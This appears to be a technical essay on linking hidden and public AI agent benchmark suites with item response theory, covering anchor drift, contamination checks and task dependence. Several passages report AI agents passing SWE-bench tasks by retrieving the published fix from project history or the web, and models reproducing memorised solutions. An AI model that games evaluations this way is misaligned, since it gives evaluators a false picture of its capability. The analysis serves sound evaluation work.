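If a₂ is close to zero for nearly all the hidden tasks, the general ability is enough for the link.

Krumdick and colleagues tested a related model with a general ability and several others that any task can draw on. They fitted it to results from 55 AI models and used it to predict the scores of ten others. When they predicted a benchmark score from 128 of the benchmark's own questions, the extra abilities barely changed the average error, which was 3.4 percentage points either way. When they used 128 questions from 16 tasks to predict scores on 112 other tasks that the ten AI models had not attempted, including the extra abilities lowered the error on every task. Linking two suites also involves predicting results on one set of tasks from results on another, so a model that fits well within each suite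 may still link them poorly.

Krumdick and colleagues warn that most of their tasks are short, and that planning and complex tool use may require abilities their data do not cover. They had 109,564 questions, but a custodian with only eleven agents can't estimate several abilities reliably. The most practical check for that custodian may be to compute the link separately for each developer's models, as in a test of population invariance.

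### Progress that lifts every score

Newer models tend to be trained with more computing power, better data and better methods, which improve many skills at once. Skills can therefore correlate across models even if they have little to do with each other, just as height and vocabulary correlate among children of different ages. Suppose each of two skills equals a shared trend over time, with variance 3, plus an unrelated part, with variance 1. The skills then correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 across all models, but at zero among models released in the same month, because the trend is constant within that month.

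Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the main factor (R² = 0.505). He then removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis, extracting three factors each time to compare their shares. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the effect could be large or absent. With one row per base model, the fall was 24.1 points. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment, which suggests that progress over time does not fully explain the main factor.

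*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports an even closer connection. Training compute alone and release date alone each predicted the main component of benchmark scores with an R² above 0.91. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) raises the same problem for model size. It describes a study of 29 models in which the largest factor, labelled "Comprehension", correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. According to Zhu, Kearns's own analysis of a public leaderboard found that adjusting for model size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

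Language models may also really have one main ability. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that the shared training objective of predicting internet text dominates performance on many different benchmarks. The researchers check this on five subjects from MMLU, which has only multiple-choice questions, so their results are weak evidence about agents that have to plan and use tools for hours.

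Users usually compare agents released at about the same time, so a custodian should also check the link using only agents from the same release window. The correlation between suites will be lower among these agents even if both suites measure the same ability, because the agents differ less and luck accounts for more of the variation in scores. If two recent agents rank in opposite orders on the two suites, and the reversal is too large to be luck, that is stronger evidence of a second ability than a lower correlation.

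### SWE-bench Verified and PortBench

CAISI's scores from May 2026 allow a rough test of whether one public and one hidden software suite measure the same ability. If all the tasks within each suite were equally hard and the Rasch model held, the log-odds of an agent's score, ln(P/(1 − P)), would equal the agent's ability minus the suite's difficulty, θ − b. The drop in log-odds from the public suite to the hidden one would then equal the difference in difficulty between the suites, and would be the same for every agent.

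| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 1.36 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's score falls by 30 points, and GPT-5.4 mini's falls slightly further from nearly the same public score. The drop is therefore not peculiar to DeepSeek, which weakens the case that its developer tuned it to public benchmarks. GPT-5.5 is the exception, because its score hardly falls.

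One explanation is that PortBench separates models more sharply. The four models span 0.46 logits on SWE-bench Verified and 1.63 on PortBench, about 3.6 times as much. A straight line through the log-odds of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini predicts a PortBench score of 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44%, and 69% for Opus 4.6, which scored 60%. This is a tolerable fit given standard errors of around 4 or 5 points on PortBench, and a link with the right value of A could adjust for the difference in spread.

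CAISI's July results make this explanation much less convincing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 60.7% on PortBench, where the same straight line predicts 95%. Opus 4.8 is 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the public suite and 17 points behind on the hidden one. The standard errors of these differences are about 2 and 5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the reversal, and a steeper test would widen the gaps between models without changing their order.

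A ceiling on the public suite would compress the top scores. If the tests for a tenth of SWE-bench Verified's tasks rejected even correct repairs, the highest possible score would be 90%. With scores rescaled to that maximum, the four models in the table would span 0.74 logits, and PortBench would spread them 2.2 times as widely as SWE-bench Verified does, instead of 3.6 times. The ceiling can't be much lower than 90%, because Claude Mythos Preview scored 89.6% in July. A ceiling, like a steeper test, can't explain why Opus 4.8 is ahead on one suite and behind on the other.

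Training on public tasks could reverse the order, and so could looking up the existing fix, a form of cheating on SWE-bench Verified that CAISI has documented. Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but less than 1 point higher on PortBench. We would expect this if Opus 4.8 had seen more of the public answers, but also if it had become better at fixing bugs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini come from the same developer but fall by very different amounts, so exposure could explain the whole pattern only if it differed greatly between them.

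The remaining possibility is that the suites require different skills. In SWE-bench Verified an agent fixes a reported problem in existing code, and in PortBench it rewrites a whole tool in another language. A model could be good at finding a fault but poor at keeping a long rewrite consistent. This is the most natural explanation for the reversal, although exposure can't be ruled out from the scores alone. Either way, no single conversion between the two suites works for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

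CAISI published only the percentages and did not make this comparison of log-odds. The comparison is at best a rough guide, because average scores don't show how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If all of a suite's tasks have difficulty b = 0, raising an agent's ability from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds of its average score by 1. If half the tasks have b = −2 and half have b = 2, the same improvement raises the log-odds by only 0.45. PortBench could therefore look steep only because its tasks are similar to one another in difficulty.

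PortBench's partial credit is another reason for caution, because the log-odds of the percentage of test cases passed are not the log-odds of completing a task. In May, CAISI described the SWE-bench Verified score as the share of tasks solved, but in July it described the score as the share of test cases passed, although the scores for the same models agree after rounding. None of this would produce the reversal if both suites measured one ability and better agents scored higher on each.

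### Anchors that cover only part of the suite

Anchors measure how far the custodian's agents differ from the public ones, but only in the skills that the anchors require. Suppose the custodian's agents are 1 logit better than the public agents at coding and 2 logits better at planning. If the anchors are all short coding tasks, the link places the custodian's agents 1 logit above the public average. The public agents would solve a hidden planning task with difficulty b = 0 half the time, while the custodian's agents would solve it 88% of the time. Because the link sets the custodian's agents' ability at 1, it gives the task a difficulty of −1, so their extra planning ability makes the task look 1 logit easier than it is.

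The usual advice in educational testing is therefore for anchors to match the whole test in content, difficulty and the mix of abilities they require. If 40% of a hidden suite is long projects, about 40% of the anchors should be long projects too. Anchors from SWE-bench Verified would all be bug fixes, so they would be a poor match for PortBench. CAISI could release a few porting tasks as anchors, though those tasks would no longer be hidden, or look for similar tasks in another public suite.

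In *Exploring the Accuracy of MIRT Scale Linking Procedures for Mixed-format Tests*, Li, Chen and Li (2018) simulated anchors that covered only part of a test. Their mathematics test had 40 multiple-choice questions and 12 written-answer questions, and each format measured a separate ability. They varied the correlation between these abilities and ran each simulation 20 times with 3,000 students. They linked two forms with the Stocking–Lord method, treating the whole test as a measure of one ability. A perfect link would have given the linking constants A = 1 and B = 0.

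| Correlation between abilities | Multiple-choice anchors only | Anchors in both formats |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A = 1.00, B = −0.01 | A = 1.01, B = 0.01 |
| 0.8 | A = 0.99, B = 0.00 | A = 1.00, B = 0.01 |
| 0.5 | A = 0.95, B = 0.05 | A = 1.00, B = 0.01 |

The errors are small at a correlation of 0.5, where a student at 2 converts to 1.95 with multiple-choice anchors and a student at −2 converts to −1.85. But the simulation drew the students' abilities from a distribution with an average of zero on both formats, so it had no groups that differed more on one format than on the other, which is the kind of difference these anchors can fail to detect. In the coding and planning example, the gap between the new agents and the public ones is larger on one ability than on the other, and the resulting error was a whole logit.

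Multidimensional linking converts several abilities at once. With two abilities, A becomes a table of four numbers, which can rotate and stretch the scales, and B becomes a pair of shifts. Li, Chen and Li concluded that multidimensional linking worked better than a one-ability link when the formats measured different abilities, but that it still needed suitable anchors. In the model with a separate ability for each format, multiple-choice anchors alone gave a shift of 0.2 for the written-answer ability instead of the correct value of zero, because they provided little information about where that scale's zero should be. With anchors in both formats, the shift was 0.0.

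To link the suites on two abilities, a custodian would have to estimate six numbers rather than the two needed for a one-ability link, usually from far fewer than 3,000 test-takers. It may be better to divide both suites into categories, such as short repairs and long projects, and link each category separately. Each link would have fewer tasks, but an agent that was strong in only one category would no longer distort the link for the other.

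### The case for a single scale

A single scale is simple to explain, needs little data and often predicts well. CAISI chose the 1PL model for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance." Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but they find that it predicts most benchmark scores well.

Zhu's results show how much a second or third ability might improve predictions. He left out each of the four professional and tool-use benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. With linear prediction methods, this improvement was larger than chance would explain, but with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the three factors predicted worse than the average. Zhu concludes that a benchmark's designers should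 test both whether it forms a factor of its own and whether extra factors help to predict it, since the two tests can give different results.

Explaining 77% of the variation still leaves a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. On a public suite where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 7 points, and using three factors reduces it only to about 6.5. This is accurate enough to separate strong agents from weak ones or to follow progress over several years, but not to treat a particular hidden score as equal to a particular public score. The extra factors don't capture the source of most of the error.

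An overall scale can also mislead readers who are interested in one kind of task, even if the scale is estimated perfectly. For example, on CAISI's overall scale, GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On a separate scale for security tasks, GLM-5.2 is level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

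## Whether anchor tasks keep their difficulty

Anchors that match a hidden suite in content can still give a wrong link if they have become easier for some agents than for others. Test theory calls this differential item functioning (DIF), where two groups of test-takers with the same ability have different chances of answering a question correctly. The definition compares groups of the same ability because a more able group will do better on every question. Anchor drift is DIF between two groups of agents or two dates, and it shows up as a change in an anchor's difficulty relative to other tasks. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) counts DIF among the tools that educational testing has refined over decades, and notes that many AI benchmarks are published without such tools.

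Public anchors are especially likely to drift in difficulty, because developers may train on their published solutions and an agent with internet access can look up those solutions during the test. Neither problem affects hidden tasks unless they leak, so with each new generation of models the anchors may become easier relative to the rest of the hidden suite.

Exposure also affects hard tasks more than easy ones. Suppose an agent recalls the published fix on half its attempts and works normally on the others. Its success rate on a task it would otherwise solve 10% of the time rises to 55%, which looks like a fall in difficulty of 2.4 logits. On a task it would otherwise solve 90% of the time, the rate rises to 95%, an apparent fall in difficulty of only 0.7 logits. The hardest anchors, which a custodian needs to measure the strongest agents, are therefore the most vulnerable to exposure.

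### One exposed anchor, then five

In the earlier five-anchor example, the custodian added 0.5 to every hidden ability because the anchors' public difficulties were on average 0.5 higher than their hidden ones. Now suppose the public difficulties come from older agents, while the custodian's newer agents have seen the solution to the fifth anchor. That anchor's hidden-scale difficulty falls from 1.3 to −0.2. The table gives the difference between each anchor's public and hidden difficulties in the original example, with only the fifth anchor exposed, and with all five exposed.

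| Anchor | Original | Fifth exposed | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| **Mean** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| **Median** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With one exposed anchor, an agent at 0.7 on the hidden scale converts to 1.5 on the public scale instead of 1.2. This error of 0.3 logits equals about 52 points on CAISI's scale, nearly twice the ±28-point margin that CAISI gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A custodian that used the median difference would overrate the agent by 0.1 logits.

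If all five anchors become easier by 1.5 logits, their differences move from a range of 0.4 to 0.6 to a range of 1.9 to 2.1, so they agree as closely as before. The column shows no sign of a problem, and using the median instead of the mean doesn't help. But the agent's score now converts to 2.7, so the link overrates the agent by 1.5 logits, or about 260 points.

Comparing anchors with one another can reveal only drift they don't share. If they all become easier together, the results look the same as if the hidden suite were harder. In the example, the average hidden task appears to have a difficulty of 2.0 on the public scale, but its real difficulty is 0.5.

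This error can hide the exposure that a custodian built the hidden suite to detect. If the whole public suite has leaked, an agent with a true ability of 1.2 logits will perform on it like an agent at 2.7. A sound link would place its hidden result at 1.2, and the 1.5-logit gap would be a warning that its public score depends on exposure. A link through the exposed anchors places the hidden result at 2.7 as well, so the gap disappears.

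The converted score would still predict the agent's public score fairly well. At 2.7 the agent should pass about 89% of the anchors, compared with 70% at 1.2, and it may do so because its training data contains the solutions. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent would do as well on new problems of the same difficulty. The link is also unfair between agents, because it adds the same shift to every score. If the custodian calibrated the anchors mainly on exposed agents, an agent with no exposure gets the same increase.

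### Finding the anchors that drifted

The simplest check is displacement, the distance that new data would move an anchor from its fixed value. Coniam, Lee and Lampropoulou (2025), in *From Displacement to Stability*, applied it to two English tests with data from more than 100,000 test-takers. They released every anchor displaced by more than 0.5 logits, refitted the scale, and repeated this until no anchor exceeded the limit. The reading test went from 76 anchors to 30 in the first round and ended with 27. The listening test went from 36 to 10.

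Coniam and colleagues regard these losses as quality control, not as a sign of instability. The anchors' original difficulty values came from expert judgement, so many of the displacements may have arisen because the experts misjudged a question, not because its difficulty changed. An evaluator whose anchors were calibrated on real results should lose fewer. Losing almost two thirds of the anchors also makes it harder to be sure that the remaining ones are sound.

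Removing all the suspicious anchors at once can discard good ones. Suppose exposure makes the fourth and fifth anchors 1.5 logits easier each. The average difference rises to 1.1, so the first and third anchors now look 0.6 and 0.7 logits too hard. A limit of 0.5 would remove these two good anchors along with the exposed ones. If the custodian instead removes only the worst anchor each time and then recalculates, the fourth is dropped first, then the fifth, and the average difference returns to 0.5.

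The robust z statistic avoids the average altogether:

z = (difference − median difference) / (0.74 × interquartile range)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the differences, and the factor 0.74 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the differences are normally distributed. A common cutoff is 1.645 in either direction. With only the fifth anchor exposed, its z is about 18, far beyond the cutoff. But the third anchor, which is sound, is also flagged with a z of −2.7, because four of the five differences are so close together that a deviation of 0.2 logits is enough to exceed the cutoff. With two exposed anchors, the interquartile range grows from 0.1 to 1.4, so both have a z below 1.5 and the check flags neither. The statistic works better with a few dozen anchors.

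The Mantel–Haenszel method looks for DIF directly, without fitting an IRT model. The analyst sorts agents into bands by their score on other tasks, then compares the odds of solving the anchor for older and newer agents within each band. Here are some invented results for one anchor:

| Score on other tasks | Older agents | Newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 20 attempts passed | 10 of 20 |
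| High | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

To combine the bands, the analyst multiplies newer passes by older failures in each band, divides by the band's total number of attempts, and adds up the results. The same sum for newer failures and older passes goes underneath:

odds ratio = (10×16/40 + 16×8/40) / (10×4/40 + 4×12/40) ≈ 3.3

The newer agents have about 3.3 times the odds of solving the anchor task compared with older agents at the same score, so the task is about 1.2 logits easier for them.

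The result depends on which other tasks the analyst uses to match the agents. If those tasks are public and have leaked too, the newer agents look more able than they are, and the odds ratio falls towards 1. If the analyst matches agents by their scores on the hidden tasks instead, they can detect even drift that all the anchors share. But the custodian then has to run the older agents on the hidden suite, and there are so few agents that many score bands would be nearly empty.

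Robust linking keeps suspicious anchors but gives them less influence. Jewsbury and colleagues on the Duolingo team use it and also remove some anchors. Before the final linking, they fit a provisional mean/sigma link, drop the tenth of the anchors that lie furthest from it, and repeat this up to five times. If each round drops a tenth of the remaining anchors, five rounds discard about 41% of the original anchors, whether or not they have drifted. The team can discard this many because its question bank is so large.

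All of these methods rest on an assumption about how many anchors, or other tasks, are sound:

| Method | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the differences | Any changes in difficulty cancel out |
| Displacement | Enough anchors are sound to place the new agents roughly correctly |
| Robust z | More than half the anchors are sound, and fewer than about a quarter have drifted in any one direction |
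| Mantel–Haenszel | Most of the tasks used for matching are sound |
| Iterative removal | Sound anchors outnumber any group that drifted together |
| Robust linking | Only a minority of anchors have drifted |

If three of the five anchors become easier by 1.5 logits, iterative removal discards the two that kept their difficulty. The remaining three agree closely, but the resulting link overrates the agent by about 1.5 logits. In educational testing, one can usually assume that most anchors keep their difficulty. In a public agent suite, exposure could affect most of the tasks at once, because a developer that collects one task may well collect them all.

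### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what pupils across the United States know, encountered shared drift long before AI benchmarks existed. In 1986, its average reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have fallen sharply since 1984. A whole country's reading ability rarely changes that much in two years, so the organisers suspected a problem with the test.

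*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, 1990) investigated an apparent decline in scores between the 1986 assessment and the previous one. The two shared many questions, but the 1986 booklets changed the order of the questions, the material around them, the timing and the answer format. In 1988 the assessment gave the old and new kinds of booklet to randomly chosen groups of pupils. Pupils did worse on the same questions in the new booklets, and this accounted for much of the apparent decline.

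The anchors here became harder, whereas exposure makes them easier, but both changes cause the same kind of error. Many of the questions shifted in the same direction even though their wording hadn't changed, so comparing them with one another would not have shown how much of the decline was real. The experiment could show this because random assignment made the two groups equally able. A custodian can get similar evidence only from outside the anchors, such as from agents or tasks it knows were not exposed.

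### Exposure in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified would be a natural source of software anchors because many evaluators have published results on it. OpenAI created it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, both relevant to drift.

Models have seen the answers to some tasks, which can make those tasks easier. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or details of the task's text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away too much.

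These tests show that the information is in the models, but not how often an agent uses it in a normal attempt. OpenAI also found evidence that models succeed more often on tasks they have seen, but it didn't publish the size of the effect or the share of tasks involved. A custodian therefore can't calculate a correction from the audit.

The other problem is faulty scoring. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose to review the ones that o3 often failed. In one flawed task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description, so an agent can write a correct repair and still fail because it gave the function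 another name.

Such a flaw harms a link mainly when the task is not equally unfair to every agent. An agent that has seen the original fix can know the required name, so exposure turns a nearly impossible task into an easy one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included an unstated parameter and the software version that introduced it. A custodian should therefore screen for unfair tests before choosing anchors, even without evidence of a leak.

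### Broken and retrieved answers in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its February audit had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by investigating agents, in which a researcher made the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable and that some tests require exact class names.

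The July audit concerns broken tasks, not exposure, but the scores suggest that agents can pass some of the broken tasks. The best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, an agent might pass because it guessed or recalled an unstated requirement. The scores alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

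Agents can also find the answer inside the test environment. The official SWE-bench Pro environments included each software project's history of changes, including the later change that fixed the problem. Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents, relays a report that Claude Opus 4.6 used this history on 21 of 100 tasks with one popular scaffold. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the benchmark after finding copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports altering the official environment to prevent this before testing its model.

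Hyrax (2026), another software vendor, reports a larger test in which the coding company Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieving the fix from the project history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The agent had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without help. The drop is 0.9 in log-odds, which would badly distort a link if the public difficulties came from runs without this access and the custodian's anchor runs allowed it.

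Anchor tasks are likely to drift in difficulty for longer when models remember solutions from training than when they look them up during a test. A custodian can prevent lookups by deleting the project history and cutting off the internet, but can't remove a solution from a model's training data.

### Public, held-out and commercial tasks

SWE-bench Pro has two non-public parts that could help measure exposure. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark's 1,865 tasks into 731 public, 858 held-out and 276 commercial tasks. The public and held-out tasks come from open-source projects with licences that discourage companies from using the code in commercial training data. The commercial tasks come from 18 private codebases that the team bought from startups. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, publishes scores on the commercial tasks but not the tasks themselves.

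The table compares the original scores. The public scores come from runs with a limit of 50 steps per task, which seems to match the limit in the commercial runs. The last column gives the fall in log-odds from the public part to the commercial part.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% | 0.55 |
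| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 0.32 |

The average fall is about 0.5. Most of these figures have a standard error of around 0.2, so the differences between models may be due to chance, and a single conversion fits all six models reasonably well. Comparing scores from different settings can easily produce a much larger gap. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public tasks in a later run with looser limits, and Morph compares that figure with the 9.1%, a gap of 34 points.

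Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, presents the lower commercial scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. That may be right, but exposure is only one possible reason for the fall, and startup code may also be harder to work with. The choice of projects could move the average by several points too, since success rates on the public part range from below 10% on some projects to above 50% on others.

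The held-out tasks would give a cleaner comparison, because Deng and colleagues designed them to mirror the public ones. The code for the held-out tasks is also on the internet, but their descriptions are not. If agents did worse on the held-out tasks, the most likely explanation, apart from chance differences between the projects, would be that publication had made the public tasks easier. Scale Labs keeps the held-out tasks for its own analysis and does not publish the results on its leaderboards, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

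They can, however, watch whether the gap between public and commercial scores grows over time. The projects in each part stay the same, so any constant difference in difficulty cancels out. Morph lists scores as of September 2026 for four newer models that ran with the same scaffold on both parts:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 0.41 |
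| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 0.63 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 0.19 |

The average is now about 0.4. If publication had made the public tasks 1.5 logits easier for these models, as in the invented example, we would expect a fall of around 2. This is fairly good evidence that the public tasks had not drifted that far for these four models, although the scaffold and limits differ from those of 2025. It does not rule out exposure to the underlying projects, which were public long before the benchmark, and that exposure may have helped both generations equally. It also does not cover later models such as Claude Opus 5.5, for which Morph lists only a developer-reported public score.

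The newer scores are also weak evidence against using one conversion for every model. GPT-5.4 is 7 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tasks but 4 points behind on the commercial ones, a reversal about twice its standard error.

### Cleaner anchors and their costs

Custodians could keep the anchors secret and share them only with each other. Two government institutes might each run the same 30 unpublished tasks alongside their own hidden suites. Developers could not train on the anchors unless they leaked, but one leak would damage both suites' links to the anchors. Each institute would therefore depend on the other's security, and running the tasks on a hosted model would expose them to the company hosting it. The anchors would also connect only the two hidden suites. To place scores on a public scale, someone would have to run agents with known public results on the secret anchors,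 and outsiders would have to trust the reported results.

A custodian could instead publish some of its hidden tasks after using them. It would already know their difficulty from when they were secret, and other evaluators could run them on agents whose training ended before publication. The published tasks would link the hidden and public suites and give outsiders real tasks to inspect. But each batch would stay uncontaminated only until the next generation of models, and the hidden suite would shrink. If the CWE-bench team retired 30 of its 150 hidden tasks every year without writing replacements, it would have none left after five years.

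Newly written twins keep the design of a public anchor but change the details. A twin of a security task might put the same kind of weakness into a different codebase. Suppose older agents pass 40% of both the originals and the twins, while newer agents pass 80% of the originals and 50% of the twins. The newer agents are slightly better at this kind of task, but the originals are now about 1.4 logits easier for them than the twins, most likely because of exposure to the originals. The custodian can then use the twins as anchors instead.

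Twins are expensive because experts have to write and check each one. OpenAI describes privately written tasks in general as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. A twin may also be harder or easier than its original. If these differences are random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, their average over 25 pairs has a standard error of about 0.1 logits. Averaging would not remove a consistent error, such as a team always writing slightly harder twins, so the comparison on older agents is essential.

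To detect drift that all the anchors share, the custodian can run both the anchors and the hidden suite on older models known to have finished training before the anchors' solutions appeared. In the five-anchor example, these older agents would give a shift of 0.5, while the newer agents give 2.0. The difference of 1.5 logits is the shared drift, which comparing the anchors with one another could not detect. As long as the hidden tasks have not leaked, the custodian can use the older agents' shift of 0.5 to convert the newer agents' abilities too.

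This remedy needs no new tasks, but suitable models may be hard to find. They must have been trained before the solutions became public, which can be years before the benchmark appeared. Many SWE-bench Verified fixes were on the internet before 2023, and few models from that time can work as agents. Companies withdraw old models, and those still available may fail almost all the hard tasks. A developer's stated training date may also leave out later rounds of training.

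Newer agents may also have genuinely improved more on the anchors than on the hidden tasks, for example because developers concentrated on short bug fixes. Testing older models alone can't distinguish this from exposure. Twins can, because a real improvement should carry over to a new task of the same kind. A custodian with little money could therefore start with the older models and pay for twins only if the two generations give clearly different shifts.

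## Whether agent tasks are independent of one another

When anchor tasks drift together, their agreement looks like confirmation from many separate tasks. Results on other tasks can also duplicate each other's evidence. Local independence is the assumption that task results are independent at a given ability, so an agent's chance of solving both of two tasks is the product of its chances of solving each.

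An agent with a 50% chance of solving each of two tasks will solve both 25% of the time if the tasks are independent. But if the second task has the same bug as the first in a different file, so that the agent solves either both or neither, it will solve both 50% of the time. The second result then adds no information, yet a Rasch fit still counts 0.25 units of information for each task. With 20 such pairs, the fit would give a standard error of 0.32 logits for the agent's ability, as if there were 40 separate results, when the correct figure is 0.45 because there are only 20.

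Tasks are dependent when a particular agent, or a particular run, does better or worse on a whole group of them than the agent's ability predicts. The usual example from schools is a reading test with several questions about one passage. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) lists the consequences of ignoring such dependence: biased estimates of the questions' properties, overstated reliability and biased equating. Tasks that are hard for every agent can still be independent, because the fit gives them high difficulties.

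### Where dependence comes from

Tasks from one code repository share its structure, conventions and tools. An agent that knows Django, a widely used web framework, has an advantage on every Django task, and one that can't run Django's tests has a disadvantage on all of them.

Staged tasks are dependent by design. Suppose an agent must find a flaw, write an exploit and then repair the code, and each step requires the one before. If the custodian scores the steps as separate tasks, failing the first step counts as three failures. If the agent completes the first step in 60% of attempts, and each later step in 80% of the attempts that reach it, it fails all three steps in 40% of attempts. It would fail all three only 13% of the time if they were independent tasks with the same overall success rates (60%, 48% and 38%).

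A broken tool can also make task results dependent. If an agent's browser crashes at the start of a run, the agent may fail all five tasks that need a browser, and its estimated ability falls as if it had failed five times for separate reasons. If those tasks are public anchors and the browser is broken only in the custodian's setup, they look harder there than in the public results, which distorts the link just as shared drift does.

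Memory makes later tasks depend on earlier ones. An agent that keeps notes may solve the fourth task because it solved the third, so task order also matters. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the usual table of results assumes independent items, and that evaluations lasting hours or days violate this assumption.

Repeated attempts by one agent at one task are usually the most closely related results of all, since every attempt meets the same obstacles.

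### The effective number of anchors

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents break European Union law, has 600 requests, which are variations on 60 originals. The ordinary standard error of an agent's average score assumes that the 600 scores are independent. The researchers therefore add a correction for every pair of requests from the same original, equal to the product of the two scores' differences from the average. If an agent's scores on requests from the same original tend to be high or low together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

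When every group has m members and any two members have a correlation of ρ, this correction multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The n tasks are then worth a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a custodian uses 40 anchors, five from each of eight repositories. Each anchor's estimate of the shift between the scales has some error, and errors within a repository correlate at 0.3. The effective number is

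40 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 18

If each anchor's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the standard error of the average shift is 0.12 logits, compared with 0.08 for 40 independent anchors.

This approximation assumes equal groups, the same correlation in each, no correlation between groups and equally precise anchors. The correlation of 0.3 is also invented. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found repository-level correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 in agents' working sessions, but for three measures of behaviour (divergence, omission and repair), not for task success. At those values, the 40 anchors would count as about 25 to 30 independent anchors.

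Adding anchors from the same repositories soon stops helping. With ρ = 0.3, fifty anchors from each of the eight repositories, 400 in all, would count as only 25 independent anchors. Forty anchors spread over 20 repositories would count as 31 and cost a tenth as much to run.

### Clustering in current suites

Some popular suites are heavily clustered. Epoch AI reports that the full SWE-bench draws its 2,294 tasks from 12 repositories, and that 850 of the tasks (37%) come from Django. In SWE-bench Verified, Django's share is 46%, according to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026).

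A custodian that picked 40 anchors at random from SWE-bench Verified would get about 18 Django tasks. Suppose the other 22 came evenly from the remaining 11 repositories, two from each. When groups differ in size, m is the group size averaged over tasks, which is 9.2 here, so the 40 anchors count as about 12 independent tasks at ρ = 0.3. A less even spread of the other 22 would lower that count further.

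*RealSWE* (2026) measures concentration by the effective number of repositories, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each repository's share of the tasks. For these 40 anchors it is 4.3, which is also the effective number of anchors if tasks from the same repository are perfectly correlated. In RealSWE's selection of 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, no repository contributes more than 12.3% of the tasks. A custodian could set a similar limit when choosing anchors.

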